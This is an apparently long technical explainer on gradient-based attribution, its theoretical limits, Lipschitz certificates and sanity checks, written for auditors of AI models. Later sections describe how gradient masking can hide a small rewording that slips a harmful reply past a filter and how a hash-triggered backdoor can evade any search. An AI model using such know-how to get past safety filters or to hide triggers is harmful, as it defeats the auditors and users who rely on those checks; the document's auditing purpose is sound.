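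The two methods also differ on conjunctions. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x1, while the Shapley value attributes half to each input. If a model misbehaves only when two conditions hold together, an auditor using integrated gradients could overlook one of them. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) calls it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer over the other.

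### Choosing a baseline

For the two-unit network at (2, 2), integrated gradients gives these attributions with four different baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 14.5 | −3.5 | 11 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 8 |
| (3, 3) | 24 | −11 | −2 | −13 |

A common recommendation is to pick a baseline where the output is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output. The first two rows both meet that condition but give x2 different attributions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also recommends that the baseline be an input with no signal, such as a black image. An image of a microscope altered imperceptibly to have an elephant score of zero would be a poor baseline for explaining "elephant".

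Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what difference one wants to explain. For DNA sequences, they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled versions of the sequence. For an auditor who suspects a sentence in a retrieved document, the natural baseline is the same transcript with that sentence replaced by a harmless one of equal length.

When no single baseline stands out, the auditor can average the attributions over many. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes this for DeepLIFT and for integrated gradients, where it is called expected gradients. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives that the averaged attributions sum to the output minus the mean output over the baselines. For the two-unit network, averaging the first two rows gives attributions of 12.75 and −1.75. But an average can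 hide that x2 mattered against one baseline but not the other.

### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Gradient maps of image classifiers often look speckled, because the gradient varies sharply between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad (2017) averages the gradient over m copies of the input with random noise added:

SmoothGrad = (1/m) × [∇f(x + noise 1) + … + ∇f(x + noise m)]

The plain gradient of the two-unit network at (1, 1) is (6, −3). Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 to each input turns h2 on in about 8% of copies and moves the average gradient to about (5.3, −2.1). The noise level determines how close the input must be to switching a unit on for that unit to affect the average. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) note in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that the error of such averages shrinks with the square root of the number of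 copies, m, so halving it takes four times as many copies. The averaged gradient is still a sensitivity, and its components don't sum to any particular quantity.

Grad-CAM (2016) gives up fine detail for maps that follow whole objects. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map A_k, a grid showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient and keeps the positive part of the sum:

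weight_k = average over positions of ∂S/∂A_k

score at position p = ReLU(Σ_k weight_k × A_k(p))

If two feature maps have weights 2 and −1, a position with activations 3 and 4 scores 2. A position with activations 1 and 4 scores −2, which the final ReLU sets to zero, so the method discards evidence against the class. Users normally take the maps from the last convolutional layer. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) explains this choice as a compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. The method has no direct counterpart for text.

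### DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients needs many backward passes. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, needs one. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, and records how far each unit's value differs between the two. In the backward pass it then replaces the slope of each nonlinear step with a ratio of finite differences, the multiplier:

multiplier = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input)

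For the two-unit network with baseline (0, 0), the sum inside h1 and the output of h1 both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The sum inside h2 rises by 4 and its output by 1, so its multiplier is 0.25. The attribution to x1 is (3 × 1 × 2 + 5 × 0.25 × 1) × 2 = 14.5, and the attribution to x2 is −3.5.

These are exactly the integrated-gradients values. The agreement holds for any network with one hidden layer of this kind, because each multiplier is the unit's average slope along the straight line. With more layers, the two methods can diverge. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives two networks that compute the same function:

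f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1), f and g both output 1. With baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the two inputs for f but 2 and −1 for g, whereas integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both functions. DeepLIFT therefore violates implementation invariance. Both pairs of DeepLIFT attributions sum to 1, so the completeness check cannot be used to detect the violation.

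How much this matters depends on the audit. The attribution's dependence on where a constant appears in the code is awkward for an auditor who wants to know which parts of a prompt mattered. An auditor studying how a particular network computes its output may not mind, because f and g do compute it differently.

The ratio rule also attributes min(x1, x2) entirely to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to the Shapley value.

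### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It starts with the output value as the total "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum z_j:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) × R_j

Here a_i is the value of input i and w_ij is the weight that connects it to j. At (2, 2), h1 has relevance 6 and h2 has 5. The rule gives 22 to x1, 4 to x2 and −15 to the constant, the same values as gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues cite proofs that, without adjustments for numerical stability, the original rules always equal gradient times input up to a scaling factor.

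Later rules depart from the gradient. The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, scales them by α and β with α − β = 1, and normalises each group by its own total. With α = 1 and β = 0, all of h1's relevance goes to x1 and h2's is split evenly, so x1 scores 8.5 and x2 scores 2.5. The scores sum to 11, but x2's is now positive although x2 reduced h1. The γ rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ and approaches the same result as γ grows. Binder and colleagues prove a bound on the range of αβ scores that does not depend on the size of the weights. They count this as robustness, but it may also explain why such maps change little when someone randomises a network's later layers.

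*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes two difficulties that transformers cause for LRP. Layer normalisation divides every entry of a vector by a quantity that depends on all of them, and attention multiplies vectors by weights that also depend on the input. In both cases, relevance no longer sums to the output. To solve this, Ali and colleagues (2022) treat the normalisation factors and attention weights as constants, much as Golden did, and pass relevance only through the vectors that the attention weights multiply. AttnLRP (2024) also passes relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

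Holding attention constant changes what an attribution covers. Suppose the word "password" in a question makes an attention head attend to a secret elsewhere in the prompt. With attention held constant, that head passes relevance to the secret but none to "password". Even so, *Playing the Network Backward* found that constant attention gave better maps for an image transformer, with a localisation score of 0.711 against 0.624 when the ordinary gradient passed through the attention block. However, localisation scores are higher for maps that stay on the labelled object, and a network may legitimately use the background.

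In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) also hold such factors constant, and they soften ReLU's on-off switch in the backward pass. For h2 at (1, 1), a soft switch might let through 16% of the signal instead of none. Replacing gradients with this rule gave better results in 46 of 60 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localisation, all on image models.

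### Which method satisfies which axiom

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Scores at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | No | Yes | 11, 2 |
| Gradient times input | No | No | Yes | 22, 4 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14.5, −3.5 |
| SmoothGrad (noise 0.5) | No | No | Yes | 10.4, 1.7 |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No | n/a |
| DeepLIFT (ratio rule) | Yes | Yes | No | 14.5, −3.5 |
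| LRP (α = 1, β = 0) | Only without constants | Disputed | No | 8.5, 2.5 |

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) confirms the entries on implementation invariance for SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and LRP. The sources conflict on whether LRP satisfies sensitivity. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* says that LRP solves the problem of flat functions, but if LRP's original rules equal gradient times input, they fail on flat functions too.

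Attribution methods disagree substantially in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Satisfying the axioms also does not make an attribution useful for predicting behaviour, and there are proofs that methods which are complete and linear can guarantee little.

### What is harder for language models

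Each entry of a token's embedding gets its own score, so the auditor must combine thousands of scores into one for the token. Adding them preserves the sign and completeness, but many studies instead take the length of the vector of scores, which loses both.

Baselines are also less natural for text. Unlike a black image, which is a valid input, a zero embedding corresponds to no token. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that the zero embedding is reasonable because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. But the points between zero and a real embedding don't correspond to tokens either, so integrated gradients averages gradients over inputs that never occurred in training. A padding token is a valid alternative baseline, but the points between its embedding and the input's still don't correspond to tokens.

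Choosing the metric takes as much care as choosing the baseline. Simonyan and colleagues used raw class scores rather than probabilities to generate typical images of a class, because an image can raise a class's probability only by lowering the scores of other classes. For text, the difference between two logits often fits the auditor's question better than either logit alone. Integrated gradients is linear in the metric, so a word's attribution for the difference between the "Sure" and "Sorry" logits equals its attribution for "Sure" minus its attribution for "Sorry". A prompt word that raises both logits equally gets a positive score for each and zero for the difference.

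### Jacobian Scopes

Often there is no single right next token to differentiate. In January 2026, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, proposed scores for this case. Let y be the model's final hidden vector, from which it computes the logits, and J_t the Jacobian of y with respect to the embedding of token t. For a chosen direction v, the score is the length of a vector-Jacobian product:

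influence of token t = ‖vᵀJ_t‖

One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. The three Scopes differ only in v:

- Semantic Scope uses the target token's row in the matrix W that turns y into logits. The score is then the length of the plain gradient of that token's logit.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y most alters the whole next-token distribution.
- Temperature Scope uses y's own direction. Lengthening y scales up all the logits and makes the model more confident.

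Fisher Scope starts from the KL divergence, the usual measure of change in a distribution. The divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient is zero for every prompt token. The first informative term is quadratic and depends on the matrix F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where p is the vector of token probabilities. Fisher Scope takes the leading eigenvector of F as v. This extends the familiar logit-difference metric to a full vocabulary: with only two tokens, v points along the difference between their rows of W, so the method ranks prompt tokens by the gradient of the logit difference.

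Liu and colleagues ran a removal test on six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models predicted the last word of a story passage or of a translation from German, with 1,000 texts for each task. The researchers zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the correct word's log-probability fell. The best Scope beat the better of integrated gradients and gradient times input in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

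Picking the best Scope after seeing the scores favours the new method, but only slightly, since Fisher Scope alone has the better average in 11 of the 12. The small margins are a bigger concern. For Llama 3.2 1B on story passages, the average scores (lower is better) were −1.32 for Fisher Scope, −1.28 for gradient times input and −0.26 for random removal, so most of the improvement over random removal comes from using any gradient at all.

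Results also depended on how the researchers removed tokens. When they used a padding token instead of zeros, a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 settings, and integrated gradients lost its advantage on Gemma-3 4B. The test did not include methods that delete tokens and rerun the model.

Because the scores are lengths, they cannot show whether a token raised or lowered the output. In one example, the token that most influenced "truthful" was "deceive" in the system prompt. An auditor would have to edit the prompt to learn the direction of the effect.

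### Attribution through generated text: CAGE

A model that writes out its reasoning may restate a fact from the prompt and later use only the restatement. Attributing the final answer directly to the prompt then misses that fact's influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE) to trace such indirect influence.

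CAGE applies an existing attribution method to every generated sentence or token, scoring all the text before it. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Then it multiplies the shares along each route back to the prompt and adds the products. If A is the matrix of direct shares, the total shares are A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

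Suppose a reasoning sentence depends 80% on prompt sentence P1 and 20% on P2, and the answer depends 10% on P1, 30% on P2 and 60% on the reasoning. Direct attribution ranks P2 first, with 30% to P1's 10%. With CAGE, P1 gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 58% and P2 gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 42%.

Walker and Ewetz tested five base methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured how evenly each method covered the original sentences. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. Most of the gain came from base methods that replace sentences and rerun the model. With integrated gradients, coverage rose from 0.551 to 0.635 on the smallest Llama model but fell slightly on both 8-billion-parameter models.

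CAGE also did better in all 80 comparisons in the main deletion tests, which remove prompt sentences in order of their scores. But integrated gradients with CAGE did worse than plain sentence replacement on Llama 3 8B for multi-step questions (0.412 against 0.341, where lower is better). This comparison favours sentence replacement because the test also replaces sentences.

For a safety audit, removing negative scores is the most damaging simplification. The two-unit network's attributions of 14.5 and −3.5 would become 100% and 0%. Similarly, if the model gave a harmful answer despite a system instruction that made it less likely, the explanation would omit that instruction. Rescaling also hides absolute size, because the prompt's shares sum to 1 even if the answer barely depended on the prompt. Walker and Ewetz report, however, that relaxing either constraint made the results substantially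 worse.

CAGE also keeps the transcript fixed. To find out whether the model would have reasoned differently without a given sentence, the auditor has to remove that sentence and let the model regenerate its reasoning, preferably several times.

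## Theorems on what attribution and local sensitivity cannot show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive attribution for an input does not in general mean the output will rise if that input increases, although an auditor will probably expect it to. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients. Linear here means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the attribution to an input depends only on its own function.

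### Opposite behaviour, same attribution

Two functions of a single input are enough to show the problem:

f(x) = 0.5 + |x − 0.5|

g(x) = 1.5 − |x − 0.5|

Let f and g be functions of a single input x that both equal 1 at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 1, f rises at a rate of 1 and g falls at a rate of 1. A network with two ReLUs can compute either function. Under completeness, the attribution at x = 1 equals the change in output from the baseline. If the baseline is 0, the attribution is therefore zero for both functions, as it would be for a constant function.

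The attribution can be any other number too. If we make the left-hand part of f steeper, so that f(0) = 5, the attribution at x = 1 becomes −4, although f still rises for all x above 0.5.

The general proof uses the same trick. For any behaviour near the input and any number φ, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model with that behaviour and attribution φ. They fix the function near the input and tilt it farther away until its average over the baseline has the required value. For several inputs, they sum one such function per input and use linearity to treat each input separately.

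Now suppose a user must decide, from the attribution alone, whether the output rises or falls with an input. Let the true-positive rate be the lowest probability of answering "rises" across all models that rise, and the true-negative rate the lowest probability of answering "falls" across all models that fall. The theorem states that

true-positive rate + true-negative rate ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as "responds to this input" and "ignores it". The theorem rests on these assumptions:

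- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The possible models include functions that behave as specified near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.
- The user knows nothing about the model except the attribution.
- A method must work for every possible model, including the least favourable one.

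Requiring a method to succeed on every model is a strict test, because training may never produce the models on which it fails. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. They show that for the simple family axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time for suitable baselines.

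They also trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test inputs per network, they tested whether attribution methods could identify if raising a feature raised the output, and if the output responded unusually strongly to that feature. They determined the true answers by running the network on altered copies of each input. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to nearby inputs) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were comparable to guessing on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, which rarely changes the output much by itself, so the methods may do better when tested on whole regions. The experiments did not include language models.

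### Which methods escape, and what to do instead

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete and doesn't use a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly detects whether a model responds to an input within a small enough neighbourhood. The required size depends on the model. The two-unit network's kink at (1.5, 1.5) is fairly far from (1, 1), but another network's could be a thousandth of a unit away. If the auditor fixes the neighbourhood in advance, the gradient has no guarantee either.

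The theorem does not apply to SmoothGrad and LIME because they are not complete, but that is not evidence that they work. DeepLIFT is complete, and with only one input, completeness alone determines the attribution, so DeepLIFT also gives zero for both f and g.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model about it. For example, to test whether the output depends on certain features within some range, the auditor samples random values for those features, runs the model on each and reports a dependence if the output changes. This test never gives a false alarm, but it can miss an effect confined to a tiny region. If the output can change only up to a known rate, any effect of a given size must extend over a minimum distance, so enough random samples will probably detect it.

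In one example, ten pixels may each vary by 5%, and the auditor wants to detect a 1% change in the output. About 20,000 runs give a more than 90% chance of detecting it. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and at the same rate 20 pixels would take about 200 million. Narrow questions need far fewer runs. If an auditor suspects one sentence in a transcript and has 30 harmless replacements for it, 30 runs are enough to measure how each replacement changes the metric.

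### Rankings across retrained models

Retraining a model with a different random seed may change its ranking of features without changing its accuracy. In the May 2026 preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads argue that this is unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a linear function of another. In the extreme case where x1 equals x2 in all the data, the models 3x1 + x2 and x1 + 3x2 make identical predictions but rank the two inputs in opposite orders.

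A class of models has the Rashomon property if, for every pair of features in a correlated group, it contains two models that rank the pair in opposite orders. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can then have all of these properties:

- Faithful: it orders features as the attributions of the model under study do.
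- Stable: it is the same for every model in the class.
- Complete: it ranks every pair of features. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom, which concerns sums.)

A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say x1. If the ranking is stable, x1 also comes first for the model whose attributions favour x2, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

The proof is short because the Rashomon property already contains most of the conclusion. The result's practical relevance depends on whether trained models have this property. Caraker and colleagues argue that they do when two features play symmetrical roles in the data, since swapping the features in a model gives another model that is just as accurate. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48% across 50 retrained tree models, close to the 50% expected by chance. But collinearity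 alone does not make a pair unstable, despite the paper's subtitle. In a set of loan records, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more.

Neural networks were less stable than trees. Across 20 small networks trained on the cancer data, 87% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. Repeating only the SHAP estimate, which involves random sampling, on one fixed network gave a figure of 11%. The evidence on language models is thin. Across five fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT, a small language model, 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs were unstable, but this test ranked tokens by attention weights, which the theorem does not formally cover.

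The choice of attribution method can also change which models appear stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much the saliency maps of three chest X-ray models changed during fine-tuning. The top two models swapped places with a different attribution method.

#### What the machine-checked proof covers

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Other results, such as formulas for how unevenly a tree model divides credit between correlated features, depend on further axioms about training. One axiom is that a feature's attribution is proportional to how often the model uses it. In the researchers' test on trees of depth six, the ratio of attribution to use, which should be constant under this axiom,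 varied by 66% of its mean.

Lean verifies that conclusions follow from assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real training. For example, the argument that trained models almost never give two correlated features exactly equal attributions remains informal. Using Lean did expose two contradictions in the original axioms. The paper's summary of earlier work, which Lean did not check, wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, even though integrated gradients has both properties.

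#### What averaging over models gives up

Caraker and colleagues train many models with different seeds and average their attributions to get stable rankings. Interchangeable features then tie, so the ranking no longer orders every pair of features. For example, five interchangeable features all tie in the average, whereas a single model would rank them in one of 120 possible orders.

The average also describes the training procedure rather than any one model. A deployed model may rely almost entirely on one of two tied features, and an auditor of that model needs to know which. The auditor does not need stability if the conclusions concern only that model, but has to repeat the analysis if the developer retrains it.

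Averaging can also require many models. For the breast cancer pair, the flip rate was 45% with single models and still 30% with averages of 25. It fell to zero with averages of 50, but the study had only 50 models, so each average may have used all of them, which would rule out flips. Developers are unlikely to train 25 copies of a frontier language model to explain one ranking.

### Adding the same function to every logit

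A gradient can also mislead because of the metric. Softmax computes a token's probability by dividing the exponential of its logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. If we add the same function g of the input to every logit, it cancels:

exp(f_i + g) / Σ_j exp(f_j + g) = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Adding the same differentiable function g(x) to every logit of a softmax classifier leaves its probabilities unchanged for every input, but changes the input gradient of each logit by ∇g(x). Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

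Suppose a model has only two tokens, with logits 2x1 + x2 for "Sure" and x1 + 3x2 for "Sorry". Adding g = −2x1 + 10x2 to both has the following effect at the point (1, 1):

| Metric | Gradient before | Gradient after |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Sure" | (2, 1) | (0, 11) |
| Logit of "Sorry" | (1, 3) | (−1, 13) |
| "Sure" logit minus "Sorry" logit | (1, −2) | (1, −2) |
| Log-probability of "Sure" | (0.73, −1.46) | (0.73, −1.46) |

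An auditor who differentiates the "Sure" logit would find x1 the more important input before g is added to both logits and irrelevant afterward. The logit difference does not change, because g cancels. The log-probability does not change either, because it equals the logit minus the log of the sum of exponentials, and adding g raises both terms by g.

In a transformer, anyone with the weights can make such a shift by adding one fixed vector to every token's row of the final matrix. This is one of many weight changes that leave a network's function intact. Training hardly constrains the shift, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes a related case in which an input raises every logit at the same rate K. The input has no effect on any probability, but its logit gradient is K, which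 can be arbitrarily large.

Dividing the log-probability's gradient by 1 − p removes its damping in confident models and gives the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The shift does not affect the log-odds either. Unlike a logit difference, which compares a token with only one alternative, the log-odds compares it with all the alternatives together.

Logit gradients of image classifiers nonetheless tend to highlight sensible regions. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary training makes the logits approximate the density of the training images, meaning how typical an image is of each class. In experiments on small photographs, strengthening this match made the gradients more structured and better as explanations, and weakening it did the opposite. If they are right, a clear map may partly show what a class looks like, whether or not the classifier uses those features to tell that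 class from others. They recommend that removal tests measure changes in probability or accuracy instead of logits.

Even when a gradient is not taken from raw logits, it may not predict the effect of a large input change. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that models with similar losses can have very different loss gradients. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a metric changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1.

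### From a point to a region

To support a safety claim about a whole range of inputs, an auditor needs a limit on the rate of change throughout that range. The Lipschitz constant provides one. It is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of points, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. This is also the limit on the rate of change that the random queries of Bilodeau and colleagues require. For a piecewise linear network, L is the length of the longest gradient in any linear region. The two-unit network has four regions:

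| Active units | Gradient | Length |
|---|---|---|
| h1 only, as at (1, 1) | (6, −3) | 6.7 |
| h2 only | (5, 5) | 7.1 |
| Both, as at (2, 2) | (11, 2) | 11.2 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

The Lipschitz constant is therefore 11.2, well above the gradient's length of 6.7 at (1, 1).

For larger networks, it is easier to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. The first layer can lengthen a change in the inputs by a factor of at most 2.30, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. A ReLU never lengthens a change, and the output weights (3, 5) multiply its length by at most √34, or 5.83. Their product, 13.4, is a valid bound but about 20% too high. It would be exact only if the change that the first layer amplifies most were also the one the output responds to most.

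Suppose y must not exceed 20. At (1, 1) it equals 3, which leaves a margin of 17. Dividing this margin by 11.2 shows that every point within 1.52 of (1, 1) is safe. The layer-by-layer bound guarantees safety within 1.27. Both guarantees hold, since the nearest violation is 1.97 away. Dividing the margin by the gradient's length at (1, 1) instead would give a distance of 2.53, but y reaches 26 within that distance.

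#### Why exact constants are hard to compute

The table above lists every on/off pattern of two ReLUs. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 patterns. Many of them never occur, but finding out which ones do is part of the difficulty. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

Layer-by-layer bounds are easy to compute but become looser with depth. If the bound for each of 80 layers were 20% too high, their product would be about two million times too high, and a true safe distance of 1 would be certified as only 0.0000005. Attention adds a further problem, because a standard attention block has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the size of its inputs is limited.

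A verifier, a program that searches for such guarantees, can get tighter bounds by splitting the input range. If x1 varies from 0 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 4 in the two-unit network, each hidden unit can reach 2, so y is at most 3 × 2 + 5 × 2 = 16. But h1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 0, and h2 only when x2 is 4. If we split the range at x2 = 2, the same calculation bounds y by 6 in the lower half and 10 in the upper half. The bound of 10 is exact, because y equals 10 at (1, 4). In a large network, however, the number of cases can double with every split.

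Hu, Zou and colleagues extended Lipschitz certificates to ImageNet classifiers in 2023. They trained the networks to keep the bounds tight, and the input changes they certified were too small to see. Auditors usually receive models trained without this goal. For language models, the certified distance around a token's embedding may not reach even the nearest other token, in which case the certificate covers no alternative prompt.

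### Searching for failures with gradients

An auditor can also use gradients to look for a failure directly. The search starts from an ordinary input, moves it a small step in the direction that most raises a measure of harm, recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping the input within the permitted range. For text, the search must also convert the changed embeddings back into real tokens. The auditor can confirm any failure the search finds by running the model on that input.

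If the search finds nothing, the auditor knows much less. Suppose the range is the same as before, with x1 from 0 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 4. From (1, 1), the gradient (6, −3) leads the search to lower x2 until it stops at (1, 0), where y is 6. The true maximum is 10, at (1, 4), but to reach it the search would have to cross (1, 2), where y is 0. From (0, 1), the search never moves, because both units are off and the gradient is zero. Starting from many points helps in a small example like this, but no practical number of starting points covers all the prompts a language model can receive.

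Gradients can also be uninformative even when failures are close by, a problem known as gradient masking. Suppose a filter checks a model's replies and returns only "allowed" or "blocked". Its output is constant almost everywhere, so its derivative there is zero, even though a small change of wording may get a harmful reply through. Rounding and a softmax with a probability very close to 1 also mask gradients. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Using attacks adapted to the masking, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

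An auditor can test for masking by running a search that uses only queries. If it finds failures that the gradient search missed, the gradients guided that search poorly. The auditor can also plant a known failure in a copy of the model and check whether the search finds it. Success rules out some faults in the search, but a planted failure may be easier to find than a deliberately hidden one.

In the worst case, neither kind of search can succeed. A network can compute a cryptographic hash of part of its prompt, a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original text, and misbehave only if the hash matches a stored value. If the trigger is too long to guess, the output gives no sign of whether a small change to a wrong prompt has brought it closer to the trigger, so the gradient can't guide the search. An auditor might still notice the unusual circuit in the weights.

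## Testing input attribution on models with known faults and with users

Attribution methods are hard to test because nobody knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary trained network. Researchers instead damage the network to see whether the map changes, remove the inputs that the map ranks highest, or plant a fault whose location they know. Some have also asked people to use the map to find a planted fault. Most of these experiments use image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about audits of language models.

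### Replacing the weights or the labels

A method that gives the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights cannot explain what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced each network's weights with random numbers in stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input. Inception v3 took 17 stages. After each stage, they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals.

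The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation maps did not change, however many layers were random, and neither did the Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. Guided Backpropagation computes an ordinary gradient but sets negative derivatives to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, so it discards some of the weights' influence. If the weight from h2 to y in the two-unit network were −5 instead of 5, the method would set the derivative at h2 to zero at (2, 2), and it would give the same map for a weight of −500.

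In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when pixels were ranked by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Both methods multiply by the input, which explains the resemblance. For three pixels with values 0, 0.1 and 1, random gradients of (0.8, −1.2, 0.5) give products of 0, −0.12 and 0.5, while (−1.1, 0.7, −0.9) gives 0, 0.07 and −0.9. The two sets of gradients are unrelated, but their products rank the pixels in the same order by absolute value. An auditor who looks only at unsigned maps could therefore mistake patterns in the input image for an explanation of the model's output.

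Adebayo and colleagues also trained the smaller networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks reached 95% accuracy on their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for these networks than for networks trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed sign in places but kept the digit's shape.

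An untrained convolutional network can produce a plausible map because of how it is built. In a network with one small random filter, a pixel's derivative depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the map outlines the objects. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, gave very similar pictures.

### What passing or failing means

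A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even a random network's map may highlight it. If so, the trained and random networks' maps look alike because of the task, regardless of the attribution method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks that avoid this. In one, they placed photographs of two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

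Guided Backpropagation also passed on images that combined a digit with another shape, highlighting the digit for a network trained to classify digits and the shape for a network trained to classify shapes. The evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but it suggests that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the weights after all. Plain gradients passed the same tests, so Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

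Passing is necessary, in the sense that a method whose maps never depend on the weights is useless for an audit. It is not sufficient, because a map of pure noise also passes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this for SSIM, a common measure of the similarity of two images. For two maps A and B, one of its factors is

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

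where C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero, so if both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, the factor is 0.005. The test counts low similarity as success, which makes noise look almost ideal. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and this may account for part of their good results.

An accurate method can also score badly, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. In the two-unit network at (1, 1), h2 is off and the gradient is (2, −1) times the weight from h1 to y. The output stays twice as sensitive to x1 as to x2, whatever random number replaces that weight. An accurate map should therefore look the same apart from its sign and scale.

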